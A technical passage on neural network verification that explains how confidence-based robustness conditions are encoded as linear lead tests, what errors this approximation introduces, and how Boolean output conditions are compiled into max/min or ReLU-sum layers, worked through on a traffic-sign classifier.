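Under Lipschitz robustness, the permitted change in a logit shrinks as x approaches the seed. If L·ε = 1, a logit may move by only 0.1 at a distance of ε/10, whereas a fixed limit of 1 for the whole ball would let it move by 1. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), which checks a fixed limit, notes that any counterexample to that limit also violates Lipschitz robustness with the matching constant, but the converse does not hold. The smoothness condition of Afzal and colleagues also sets a fixed limit, but on one confidence instead of all the logits. Their grammar cannot express Lipschitz robustness, because the right-hand side of that condition contains the distance between inputs and the grammar has only logits.

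Both conditions compare each input only with the seed. Under smoothness at 25 points, two perturbed photographs can therefore differ in confidence by almost 50 points. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an extreme example, the function that equals x for rational x and 0 for irrational x. It never changes faster than L = 1 allows when measured from zero, yet it is not Lipschitz-continuous in any ball around zero. A ReLU network cannot jump like this, but it can be very steep between two inputs that are both some distance from the seed.

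### From confidence to a lead in logits

To remove the exponentials, Afzal and colleagues replace confidence by the lead of a class, its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. For class t, write the lead as g. It is negative if another class is ahead. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(yₜ) gives

confidence(t) = 100 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(yᵢ − yₜ) over all classes i other than t.

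S has m − 1 terms, all positive, and the largest is exp(−g). The sum is therefore at least exp(−g) and at most (m − 1)·exp(−g). It comes close to the minimum when one rival matters and the others have negligible scores, and reaches the maximum when all rivals are tied. Inserting the two extremes gives

100 / (1 + (m − 1)·exp(−g)) ≤ confidence(t) ≤ 100 / (1 + exp(−g)).

In the altered photograph "50" leads by 0.4, which puts its confidence between 33.2% and 59.9%. The true value is 55.7%.

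Both limits rise with g, so each can be solved for the lead that corresponds to a given confidence. Take "confidence below b" first. It certainly holds if the upper limit is below b:

100 / (1 + exp(−g)) < b, so exp(−g) > 100/b − 1, so g < δ, with δ = −ln(100/b − 1).

"Confidence above b" certainly holds if the lower limit is above b:

(m − 1)·exp(−g) < 100/b − 1, so g > δ′, with δ′ = −ln((100/b − 1)/(m − 1)).

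The paper writes δ for both constants, which differ by ln(m − 1). For b = 80 and the four traffic signs, δ is 1.386 and δ′ is 2.485, so a class whose lead lies between these values may have a confidence above or below 80%.

These tests are linear. The lead of t is below δ if yₜ < yᵢ + δ for at least one rival i, which is an "or" of m − 1 atoms. It is above δ′ if yₜ > yᵢ + δ′ for every rival, which is an "and" of m − 1 atoms.

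### Why a proof carries over, and a mistake to avoid

Each replacement implies the confidence constraint it stands for. Afzal and colleagues prove by induction that a whole condition rewritten with these replacements also implies the original. If A′ implies A and B′ implies B, then "A′ and B′" implies "A and B", and "A′ or B′" implies "A or B". So if the verifier proves the rewritten condition, the original holds too, which makes the encoding sound.

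The argument depends on the grammar having no "not", because negation reverses an implication. The engineer therefore has to replace the confidence constraints in the output condition before negating it. Negating first can hide real violations.

For example, the violation formula for relaxed robustness contains "confidence in '50' is at least 80%". Applying the rule for "above" to this formula would make the verifier search only for leads over 2.485. But with logits (0, 2.2, −3, −3), the network outputs "50" with 89.1% confidence and a lead of only 2.2, so the verifier could miss the network's mistake and report a proof. In the right order, the formula covers every lead of 1.386 or more, including this one.

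### The three conditions as formulas

Relaxed robustness refers to the top class at x, which changes with x, while the grammar needs a fixed class t. For thresholds above 50% this is easy to get round, because only the top class can have more than half of the total. The condition then says that every class other than "30" has confidence below 80%. After replacement and negation, the violation formula for the 30 sign is

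(y₂ ≥ y₁ + 1.386 and y₂ ≥ y₃ + 1.386 and y₂ ≥ y₄ + 1.386)
or (y₃ ≥ y₁ + 1.386 and y₃ ≥ y₂ + 1.386 and y₃ ≥ y₄ + 1.386)
or (y₄ ≥ y₁ + 1.386 and y₄ ≥ y₂ + 1.386 and y₄ ≥ y₃ + 1.386).

For m classes, the formula has m − 1 brackets of m − 1 atoms each, which makes 9 atoms for four classes, 81 for ten and 998,001 for a thousand. Most verifiers handle such mixtures of "and" and "or" badly.

Strong robustness at 30% is much simpler. Here δ′ is 0.251, and the violation formula is

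y₁ ≤ y₂ + 0.251 or y₁ ≤ y₃ + 0.251 or y₁ ≤ y₄ + 0.251.

This condition has the same form as standard robustness with a margin added, so a verifier can check it without changes. When τ₂ is at least 100/m per cent (25% for the sign classifier), it also ensures that the class stays the same, because a class with a positive lead has the highest score.

Smoothness combines both replacements. The seed's confidence is 69.64%, so with a tolerance of 25 percentage points, the confidence in "30" must stay between 44.64% and 94.64%. The encoded condition requires a lead between 0.883 and 2.871. It is violated by a lead of 2.871 or more, which is encoded as an "and" of three atoms, or by a lead of 0.883 or less, which is encoded as an "or" of three atoms.

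If a limit falls outside the range from 0% to 100%, the logarithm is undefined and the engineer should drop that side. At 40 points, for example, the upper limit would be 109.64%, which no confidence can exceed.

### How large the error can be

Soundness covers only the verdict "proved". If the verifier reports a violation, the lead failed its test, but the confidence may still have been acceptable. The two limits on confidence show how far off the report can be. After a failed test for "below b", the confidence is at least

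100 / (1 + (m − 1)·(100/b − 1)),

and after a failed test for "above b" it is at most

100 / (1 + (100/b − 1)/(m − 1)).

These formulas are easier to read in terms of odds. A confidence of 80% in a class means odds of 4 to 1 in its favor over all the other classes combined. Replacing softmax with linear constraints can change the odds by a factor of up to m − 1, where m is the number of classes. With ten classes, that factor is 9, so a mistake reported at 80% confidence may have odds of only 4 to 9, which is a confidence of 30.8%.

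| Classes | Reported mistake at b = 80: confidence is at least | Reported drop at b = 30: confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 30.8% | 79.4% |
| 43 | 8.7% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 99.8% |

With two classes there is only one rival, so both replacements are exact. The figures in the middle column can occur when all rivals are tied at exactly δ behind the top class. With a thousand classes, the top class then has four times the weight of each of the other 999, so its confidence is only 4/(4 + 999), or 0.4%, and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

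False alarms can occur without such extreme ties. Suppose the sign classifier outputs (1.5, 3, 1.5, 1.4). "50" leads by 1.5, which is more than 1.386, so the verifier reports a violation of relaxed robustness at 80%. But the confidence is only 60.7%, because three classes with moderate logits together lower it more than one would. The counterexample is therefore spurious, although it would be real for standard robustness because the input does change the class. Under strong robustness, the confidence can be high enough while the lead is too small. The logits (3.1, 3, 1, 0) satisfy strong robustness at 30%, with "30" on top at 48.3%, but the lead of 0.1 is below 0.251, so the encoded condition fails.

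One more atom per bracket would remove the false alarm at 60.7%. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average, so S is at least (m − 1) times the exponential of (the rivals' average logit − yₜ). The logit of any class with confidence of at least b must therefore exceed its rivals' average by at least δ + ln(m − 1), which is 2.485 here. The logit of "50" exceeds the average by only 1.533. Adding this requirement to the violation formula cannot exclude a real violation, because every real violation meets it.

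It helps less when there are many classes. If half of 999 rivals are exactly 1.386 behind the top class and the rest are far below, the top class passes both tests with a confidence of about 0.8%. More atoms of this kind, for various groups of rivals, would tighten the approximation further but make the formula longer.

### Thresholds that are too low

At b = 50 the constant δ is zero, and for smaller b it is negative. The top class never has a negative lead, so it can never pass the test for "confidence below b" at these thresholds. Relaxed robustness therefore loses its exception for low-confidence mistakes and becomes standard robustness. For example, the horse that turns into a "deer" at 24.1% satisfies the definition of relaxed robustness at 30% but fails the encoded version. The first version of the paper states its result only for thresholds of at least 50%. The revised version drops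 this limit, which is still sound but doesn't help with relaxed robustness.

The same effect is more serious for smoothness. If the upper limit on confidence is 50% or less, the encoded condition fails at the seed itself. Afzal and colleagues show two handwritten digits that a network classifies correctly with 23.2% and 23.6% confidence. At a smoothness threshold of 25 points, the upper limits are below 49%, so both seeds violate the encoded condition without any perturbation.

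The two limits can also contradict each other. With ten classes and a seed at 50% confidence, a threshold of 25 points requires the lead to be both above 1.099 and below 1.099. Any smaller threshold has the same problem, so every network fails, and a "not smooth" verdict in these cases is no evidence about the network. A condition that no lead can satisfy also fails at the seed itself, so evaluating the encoded condition there catches both problems in many cases and takes only one run of the network.

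### Approximating softmax itself

The lead test needs a threshold fixed in advance. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) instead give the verifier a numerical approximation of the confidence. They use it to check a property that compares pairs of inputs, running two copies of the network side by side.

They start from the same inequalities. The confidence, as a fraction, lies between Sig(g − ln(m − 1)) and Sig(g), where g is the lead and Sig(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. (Their printed lower bound has a plus sign before the logarithm, but the derivation requires a minus, which Afzal and colleagues use when they restate it.) The sigmoid is curved, so they approximate it with 35 straight segments that are off by at most 0.005. Their verifier, Marabou, has no "if" operation, so they select the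 right segment with minimum and maximum operations.

The distance between the two bounds is greatest at a lead of ½·ln(m − 1). Leaving aside the error of the segments, it is then

(m − 2) / (√(m − 1) + 1)².

This is zero for two classes, 17 percentage points for three, and 50 for ten. With ten classes, the range is widest at a lead of 1.099, where the confidence may be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit their method to networks with two to five outputs. In one experiment, on a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the approximation narrowed a counterexample's confidence only to between 82.8% and 99.9%. The actual value was 96.9%.

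Afzal and colleagues' method has a practical advantage. For a fixed threshold, it needs only one point on the sigmoid curve, which can be computed exactly. This removes the 35 segments and their error, and leaves a condition that other verifiers can process too. In an appendix, Afzal and colleagues also argue that their bound can be tighter, but the comparison is invalid. The "lower bound" they compare is the user's threshold, which lies above the true confidence under the condition they derive, so it isn't a lower bound. Both methods have the same uncertainty about the rivals, which grows with m.

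To reduce it, a method has to keep track of the rivals separately. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, assume that the verifier has already computed a range for the difference between each rival's logit and the logit of class t. Suppose that over the whole ε-ball these ranges are

- y₂ − y₁ between −2 and −0.1,
- y₃ − y₁ between −4 and −1.5,
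- y₄ − y₁ between −5 and −2.5.

Inserting all the upper ends into the softmax formula gives the lowest possible confidence in "30", 45.2%, and inserting the lower ends gives the highest, 86.2%. Because the lowest confidence is above 30%, this proves strong robustness at 30%. The lead of 0.1 alone would not prove it, because it guarantees a confidence of only 26.9% if every rival might be as strong as "50".

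These two numbers are constants for the whole ball. Wei and colleagues tighten them with bounds that vary with the logits. Earlier methods split softmax into a sum of exponentials and its reciprocal, and enclosed each step between straight lines, so the errors added up. The new bounds keep the curved functions where the problem stays convex and use a chord elsewhere. A second set of bounds comes from writing softmax as the exponential of its logarithm, which is the negative of a log-sum-exp function.

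The upper bound from this second method is always at least as tight as the reciprocal upper bound. For lower bounds, this has been proved only for two classes. In tests on random data, the older straight-line upper bound was sometimes more than ten times looser than the constant bound, and the logarithmic upper bound roughly halved the error remaining in the reciprocal bound.

Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues also derive planes tangent to the curved bounds. This introduces a linear approximation only once, after all the steps. They tested the planes on image classifiers with attention layers, which use softmax inside the network to weight parts of the input. On a medium-sized network with perturbations of 5/256, the best new bounds certified 71.6% of images, compared with 30.0% for the older bounds.

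A test on the final logits can replace a softmax at the output, but not one inside the network. It also cannot replace the softmaxes in an ensemble that averages the confidences of several networks, because the ensemble has no single set of logits to test. For ensembles of five networks, Wei and colleagues bounded the worst average score on two measures of how good the confidences are. The gains here were small. On handwritten digits with perturbations of 4/256, the bound on one score fell from 0.726 to 0.690, while the average time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds. They caution that these times came from a general-purpose solver and show only that the problems can be solved.

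The more recent *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) also concentrates on attention. It considers a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each logit has a known range. It proves that the extreme value occurs with every logit at one end of its range, and that after sorting, only a small number of these combinations need checking. The resulting bound is the tightest that the ranges alone permit. The lowest confidence in a single class obviously occurs when that class's logit is at its lowest and all other logits are at their highest, so the theorem matters more for weighted sums over several classes.

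Getting better results than this requires information about how the logits move together. If the logits for "30" and "50" both rise by two on a brighter photograph, each has a wide range, but the difference between them doesn't change. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tracks these differences and gets tighter softmax bounds whenever the shared change cancels. To certify only which item ranks first, it compares the scores directly, without softmax.

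All of these methods require either changes inside the verifier or a separate solver, and Afzal and colleagues want to spare the user that work. Their lead test takes little computation and works across verifiers, and it may be good enough for a classifier with few classes. With a thousand classes, however, the test leaves out information contained in the individual bounds on the rival classes.

### Does confidence mean anything?

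A more basic objection is that the softmax confidence of many networks is not well calibrated, meaning that it does not match how often they are right. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network can count as safe merely because its confidence never reaches the threshold.

Dividing all the sign classifier's logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but "50" now needs a lead of 13.86 in the original logits, instead of 1.386, to reach 80% confidence and count as a mistake. This makes relaxed robustness far easier to prove, although the network's decisions are no more stable. A system that discards every reading below 80% confidence would also discard the two digits correctly recognised at about 23%.

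Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that reducing calibration error is a separate field of research. Separating the two problems is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a user how useful a proof is on a badly calibrated network. A better reply is that the proof concerns the confidence value that the rest of the system uses. If the car ignores readings below 60%, relaxed robustness at 60% shows that no perturbation in the ball can make it act on a wrong sign. This is true whether or not 60% corresponds to a 60% chance of being right. Calibration matters earlier, when the engineer chooses the threshold and decides how many correct readings the car can safely ignore.

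Good calibration would not make the check unnecessary either, because calibration is an average over ordinary images, while a verifier looks for the worst image in a small region. Afzal and colleagues found networks for German traffic signs that had 100% confidence on every seed. A perturbation within 5/255 changed the classification of an 80 sign to "120" at 99.99% confidence, and another changed that of a right-of-way sign to a warning of ice and snow at 98.19%. No useful confidence threshold would stop a car from acting on these readings, and relaxed robustness correctly fails there. However, relaxed robustness cannot detect a network that is unsure of everything. An engineer who needs usable answers should also require the seed's own confidence to reach the threshold, or check strong robustness.

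## Compiling the formula exactly, with maximum and minimum

Once linear tests have replaced the confidence constraints, every condition described so far combines atoms with "and" and "or". A few extra layers can turn such a formula into a single number computed from the logits, positive where the condition holds and negative where it fails. The verifier then only has to check whether this number can be zero or below anywhere in the ε-ball.

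### One atom, one neuron

The condition that "30" leads "50" by more than half a point is y₁ − y₂ − 0.5 > 0. The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the logits plus a constant, so we can compute it by attaching a neuron without an activation function to the classifier, with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and constant −0.5. Its output is 0.5 for the seed's logits, (4, 3, 1, 0), and −0.9 for the altered photograph's, (3, 3.4, 1, 0). If the smallest output over the whole ball is positive, the condition holds there. Otherwise, the input that produces the smallest output is a counterexample.

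This neuron adds almost no work for the verifier. The classifier's last layer is also linear, so the engineer can merge the neuron into it. Bound propagation already computes a lower bound on differences such as y₁ − y₂.

For standard robustness, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a linear layer that subtracts each logit from the logit of the seed's class. For the sign classifier, the layer's outputs are y₁ − y₁, y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃ and y₁ − y₄, which equal (0, 1, 3, 4) at the seed and (0, −0.4, 2, 3) at the altered photograph. The network is robust if no output is ever negative. The first output is always zero, so an engineer who counts ties as violations, and therefore requires positive outputs, has to leave it out.

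### Properties stored as layers

Some of the first verifiers already worked this way. For *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran four verifiers on networks that steer cars and drones, and had to write a separate translator for each tool's input format. Reluplex, one of the two earliest, read a single file that encoded the property as layers at the end of the network. Its format allowed an interval for each input and one linear inequality over the outputs. Shriver and colleagues used a modified version of Reluplex that accepts more general properties and checks whether the final neuron's output is below zero.

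Compiling the formula into layers can avoid work specific to each verifier. Planet, the other early verifier, took the property as a list of linear assertions. Neurify could check only a fixed set of properties until Shriver and colleagues changed its code. They also had to modify ERAN before it could handle networks that output a steering angle instead of a class.

The steering property requires the angle y to stay within 10 degrees of a target a, so it joins two atoms, y − a + 10 ≥ 0 and a + 10 − y ≥ 0. Both hold exactly when the smaller of the two left-hand sides, 10 − |y − a|, is at least 0. This value is 3 when y is 7 degrees from the target, so the property holds, and −2 when y is 12 degrees away, so it fails.

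### A score for every formula

The same idea works for any formula in the grammar once it contains only atoms:

- the score of an atom LE > 0 or LE ≥ 0 is the value of LE,
- the score of "A and B" is the minimum of the two scores,
- the score of "A or B" is the maximum of the two scores.

The minimum of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are, and the maximum is positive exactly when at least one is. Applying this from the innermost brackets outwards shows that, if all the condition's atoms are strict, the final score is positive exactly when the condition holds. The formula can be nested to any depth and does not need to be converted to DNF.

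Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, call this the canonical form of a verification problem. They state that linear and max-pooling layers can express any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs. A max-pooling unit, common in image classifiers, outputs the largest of its inputs. The maximum expresses "or" directly. The minimum expresses "and", and they compute it by flipping the signs of the inputs, taking the maximum and flipping the sign of the result, since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

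The same identity makes negation trivial. The score of the violation formula is the score of the output condition with its sign reversed, so the engineer can compile either one. (The confidence constraints still have to be replaced before any negation, for the reason given earlier.)

A later paper, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), restates the canonical form as a one-way implication, in which the merged network's output is at least zero if the property holds at an input. A network that always outputs 1 would satisfy this definition for every property, so proving its output positive would not show that the property holds. Soundness depends on the converse, that a positive output implies the property. Compiling the formula with maximum and minimum gives both implications.

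Putting a problem into canonical form lets one procedure prove a property with several "or"s, which earlier work had to split into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make the problem easier to solve. They built 27 test problems with a single atom each, on networks that tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and changed the atom's constant to control whether the property was true and by how much. None of the methods they compared solved more than half of these problems, so a property with a simple output condition can still be hard to prove.

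### Building maximum and minimum from ReLUs

Verifiers that lack max-pooling can still handle the scores, because one ReLU is enough to compare two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)
min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the ReLU outputs 2, so the maximum is 1 + 2 = 3 and the minimum is 3 − 2 = 1. With the two values swapped, the ReLU outputs 0 and the formulas again give 3 and 1.

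Both formulas also need the unchanged value of a or b after the ReLU layer. Scores are often negative, and if every neuron in the layer applies a ReLU, a score of −2 becomes 0. There are three ways to avoid this.

A skip connection carries the value past the layer unchanged and needs no extra neuron. According to Shriver and colleagues, few verifiers in 2019 accepted the residual blocks that contain such connections, but the networks that Afzal and colleagues used in their experiments include them.

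Two ReLUs can also represent a signed value, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) for every b. But a verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines treats the two separately, so their difference may no longer equal b in the relaxation.

Bunel and colleagues shift the value instead. If b never falls below some number l, then b − l is never negative and passes through a ReLU unchanged:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l.

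The second ReLU always outputs its input, so a verifier that knows the bound can treat that ReLU as linear. But if the bound is wrong, the formula can overstate the maximum. Suppose the engineer sets l = −5, but some input in the ball gives a = −1 and b = −7. The true maximum is −1, while the formula gives 6 + 0 − 5 = 1. A failed condition would then have a positive score, and the verifier could report a false proof. Since l has to hold over the whole ball, the engineer must compute it for each seed or find one bound that holds for all the seeds.

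To combine n scores, we compare them in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on until one score remains. This takes n − 1 comparisons in log₂ n layers, rounded up, so 1,000 scores need 999 comparisons in 10 layers. Each comparison needs one ReLU with skip connections, two with Bunel's shift, and three if a pair of ReLUs carries the signed value. When n is not a power of two, some scores are left unpaired in a layer and may also have to be carried to the next.

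Looking for shared work before building the tree can reduce the number of comparisons. A tree over the 4,975 atoms of top-5 robustness with 1,000 classes takes 4,974 comparisons in 13 layers. The smallest score among those atoms is exactly the smallest logit in the top five minus the largest logit outside it. Computing those two logits takes only 4 + 994 = 998 comparisons, in 10 layers.

### The traffic sign, compiled

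For relaxed top-2 robustness of the 30 sign, negating the violation formula given earlier yields the output condition

(y₁ > y₂ and y₁ > y₃ and y₁ > y₄)
or (y₁ > y₃ and y₁ > y₄ and y₂ > y₃ and y₂ > y₄).

Call the scores of the two brackets A and B. Compiled literally, the seven atoms take 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 comparisons. With the shortcut for pairs, they become

A = y₁ − max(y₂, y₃, y₄)
B = min(y₁, y₂) − max(y₃, y₄)
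score = max(A, B).

Both brackets use the larger of y₃ and y₄, so four ReLUs in three layers are enough:

```
layer 1:   r₁ = ReLU(y₃ − y₄)     u = y₄ + r₁     (larger of y₃, y₄)
           r₂ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂)     w = y₁ − r₂     (smaller of y₁, y₂)
layer 2:   r₃ = ReLU(y₂ − u)      v = u + r₃      (largest of y₂, y₃, y₄)
           A = y₁ − v             B = w − u
layer 3:   r₄ = ReLU(A − B)       score = B + r₄
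```

For the altered photograph with logits (3, 3.4, 1, 0), r₁ is 1 and u is 1, while r₂ is 0 and w is 3. In the second layer r₃ is 2.4, so v is 3.4, A is −0.4 and B is 2. The last ReLU receives −2.4 and outputs 0, so the score is 2 and the photograph passes. The next table repeats the calculation for the seed and the logits used earlier.

| Logits (30, 50, 80, stop) | A | B | Score | Relaxed top-2 |
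|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0), the seed | 1 | 2 | 2 | holds |
| (3, 3.4, 1, 0) | −0.4 | 2 | 2 | holds |
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | holds |
| (1, 3, 2, 0) | −2 | −1 | −1 | violated |
| (2, 0, 3, 1) | −1 | −3 | −1 | violated |

The four ReLUs assume skip connections. If every value has to pass through a ReLU, the layers also have to carry y₁ − y₄ and y₂ − y₄ past the first layer, r₂ past the second, and B past the second and third. That makes nine ReLUs with Bunel's shift and thirteen with pairs. (r₂ is never negative, so one ReLU carries it either way.)

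This condition is equivalent to the shorter one found earlier, that only "50" may overtake "30". The shorter version's score, y₁ − max(y₃, y₄), needs only one ReLU. Its sign matches the table in every row, but its value at the seed is 3 instead of 2. Bunel and colleagues describe a positive minimum as the margin by which the property holds. That is true of the compiled formula, but the margin depends on how the engineer wrote the formula. Multiplying an atom by ten would also change the margin without changing the condition. Margins are therefore comparable only between queries that share the same formula.

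### What happens at exactly zero

In exact arithmetic, the only doubtful case is a score of zero. If all atoms are strict, zero means the condition fails, and if all of them allow equality, it means the condition holds. The grammar of Afzal and colleagues permits both kinds in one formula, in which case a score of zero doesn't determine whether the condition holds. For example, under "y₁ > y₂ or y₁ ≥ y₃", the logits (3, 3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 3, 0) both score zero, but the first violates the condition and the second satisfies it. Asking the verifier to prove that the score is above zero is always sound, though it can raise a false alarm when the condition holds with a score of zero.

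The 2017 paper defines properties with "≥" but searches for counterexamples with an output of zero or less, so an output of exactly zero both satisfies the property and counts as a counterexample. The journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), removes this conflict by using strict inequalities.

Numerical errors matter most near zero. On a set of 500 collision-detection problems, Bunel and colleagues compared several ways of giving the canonical form to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints together with variables restricted to 0 or 1. Some versions stopped at the first solution whose output was zero, and some of these solutions were not real counterexamples, because large constants in the constraints had magnified small numerical errors. A version that kept minimising until the output was negative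 solved every problem correctly. Szász and colleagues point out that rounding on the hardware that runs the classifier may also turn a slightly negative difference between two logits into exactly zero.

### What the new layers cost a verifier

The added ReLUs are few compared with those in a typical image classifier, but they matter because they come at the end of the network. The state of the last ReLU in the example, r₄, depends on which of A and B is larger. At the logits (3, 1, 2, 0) only A is positive, and at (3, 3.4, 1, 0) only B is. If the ball contains inputs that produce each of these, no bound on A alone or on B alone can prove the condition. A verifier that splits on r₄ treats the inputs with A ≥ B separately from those with A < B, and only has to bound A in the first part and B in the second. The usual splitting on ReLUs therefore replaces logical reasoning that someone would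 otherwise have to program.

For a simple condition, the added layers can loosen the verifier's bounds. Suppose a verifier has found that y₁ − y₂ and y₁ − y₃ both lie between 0.2 and 2.2 throughout the ball. Checked separately, both are positive and the proof is complete. If a and b stand for these differences, their minimum is a − ReLU(a − b). The verifier's bounds allow the ReLU's input to be anything from −2 to 2, so the usual straight-line upper bound on the ReLU is (a − b + 2)/2. The minimum is then at least (a + b)/2 − 1, which guarantees only −0.8. The verifier therefore fails to prove a true condition and needs a split to recover the bound of 0.2. Standard and top-k robustness are better left as lists of atoms for this reason. The encoding is worth using when a formula mixes "and" with "or".

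These errors add up in a deep tree. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum cannot exceed 1, but the straight-line enclosure allows values up to 2 for two scores and up to 3.5 for four scores in a two-layer tree.

A max-pooling unit replaces the tree by one operation, but the verifier still has to reason about which input is the largest. Bunel and colleagues describe two treatments. A mixed-integer solver gives each input a variable that is 0 or 1, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and makes the output equal to the input it marks. Planet can split on which input is largest. Before splitting, it limits the output to

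(x₁ − l₁) + … + (xₙ − lₙ) + the largest of the lᵢ,

where lᵢ is a lower bound on xᵢ. If four scores between −1 and 1 are all at 1, this limit is 7, twice the tree's 3.5. If all four are at −1, Planet's limit is exact, while the tree's is 1.5. So neither is always tighter, and the single operator is no guarantee of a better bound.

Support for max-pooling has varied among verifiers. The original Reluplex had none, so Bunel and colleagues worked out how to convert max-pooling to ReLUs. In the survey of tools by Shriver and colleagues, Planet, ERAN and MIPVerify supported max-pooling, while Neurify handled only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. More recently, Afzal and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN on competition networks that include max-pooling layers. However, a pooling operator in an ONNX file requires input arranged like an image, so the engineer has to reshape the list of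 scores first, and a tool that supports pooling inside a convolutional network may not support it on the reshaped scores.

ReLUs are the safer choice for an encoding meant to work with any verifier, which is why Afzal and colleagues use them. They add up ReLUs rather than building a tree of comparisons, so a single layer can join any number of atoms.

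## Compiling the formula with sums of ReLUs and a margin

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the terms in a sum of ReLUs cannot cancel out. The sum is zero exactly when none of the inputs is positive. For standard robustness of the 30 sign, a suitable sum is

ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₃ − y₁) + ReLU(y₄ − y₁).

It is 0 at the seed's logits, (4, 3, 1, 0), and 0.4 at the altered photograph's logits, (3, 3.4, 1, 0), where the logit for "50" now exceeds the logit for "30".

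For any linear expressions LE₁ to LEₙ, Afzal and colleagues prove that

ReLU(LE₁) + … + ReLU(LEₙ) ≤ 0 exactly when LE₁ ≤ 0 and … and LEₙ ≤ 0.

It follows that the sum is positive exactly when at least one LE is positive. A single layer of n ReLUs therefore encodes either an "and" of atoms with "≤" or an "or" of atoms with ">", without any approximation. (A tie between "30" and "50" adds nothing to the sum, so this version treats ties as harmless.)

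Formulas that mix "and" with "or" are harder because an "and" outputs zero when it is true, while an "or" outputs zero when it is false. In "(A and B) or (C and D)" with all four atoms true, both "and"s output 0, so their sum is 0, which means false for an "or". Afzal and colleagues fix this by subtracting the signal from a constant. Multiplying the two outputs would also work, because a product is zero exactly when at least one of its factors is, but the result would no longer be piecewise linear, and they reject this option as very inefficient for verifiers.

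### The 3-SAT proof behind the idea

Afzal and colleagues took inspiration from a proof that verification is hard. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a formula that is an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network and a property, so that some input satisfies the property exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

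The construction writes true as 1 and false as 0 and has three building blocks:

- a negation computes 1 − x,
- a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),
- the "and" of n clauses adds up their outputs and requires a total of n.

The ReLU keeps a clause's output at 1 even if two or three of its variables make it true. Without this cap, a clause satisfied by three variables could make up for others that fail.

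The construction so far assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Katz and colleagues therefore add a block for each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number. They claim that requiring the block's output to lie between 0 and ε forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it doesn't. Every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. For example, the block outputs 0 for x = 2ε, which is allowed.

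This mistake breaks the printed construction. If every variable is ½, so is every negated variable. The three values in each clause then add up to 1.5, so each clause outputs 1 and the network accepts the input whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof with the block ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the hardness result stands. They also show that it holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

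Afzal explains in his thesis that the old 3-SAT construction needs values close to 0 or 1 and a formula in CNF, while the layers added by the new encoding must accept any logits the classifier produces and formulas nested to any depth.

### Flipping the signal

The layers encode the violation formula. Its negations are already inside the atoms, so each atom has the form LE ≤ 0. The engineer merges any "and" directly inside another "and" into the outer one, and does the same for "or", so that the connectives alternate from level to level.

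Every part of the formula gets a number v, and the margin parameter η, a small positive constant, separates true from false. A true "and" has v ≤ η, and a true "or" has v ≥ η. Afzal and colleagues convert one kind of signal to the other with an operation they call flip, defined as flip(b, v) = b − v. The complete rules are:

```
atom LE ≤ 0 inside an "or":    v = LE + η
atom LE ≤ 0 inside an "and":   v = −LE + η

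"and" of k parts:   v = ReLU(b − v₁) + … + ReLU(b − vₖ),   b = η(1 + 1/k)
"or" of k parts:    v = ReLU(b − v₁) + … + ReLU(b − vₖ),   b = 2η
```

An atom inside an "or" is treated as an "and", so it is true exactly when v ≤ η. An atom inside an "and" is treated as an "or", so it is true exactly when v ≥ η. Inserting these values into the rules turns an "and" of k atoms into a sum of terms ReLU(LE + η/k), and an "or" of atoms into a sum of terms ReLU(η − LE).

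The constants b follow from the thresholds. In a true "and", every part has a value of at least η, so each term is at most η(1 + 1/k) − η = η/k, and the k terms sum to at most η. In a true "or", at least one part has a value of at most η, so its term alone is at least 2η − η = η.

If the whole formula is an "or", the verifier has to prove that the final output is always below η. If it is an "and", the output must always be above η. Either way, the new VNN-LIB file contains only one atom about the output.

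Afzal notes that η must not be zero. With η = 0, an "or" of "and"s would consist of terms ReLU(0 − v), where v is a sum of ReLUs and so never negative. The output would be zero for every input, so every input would count as a violation.

### A worked example

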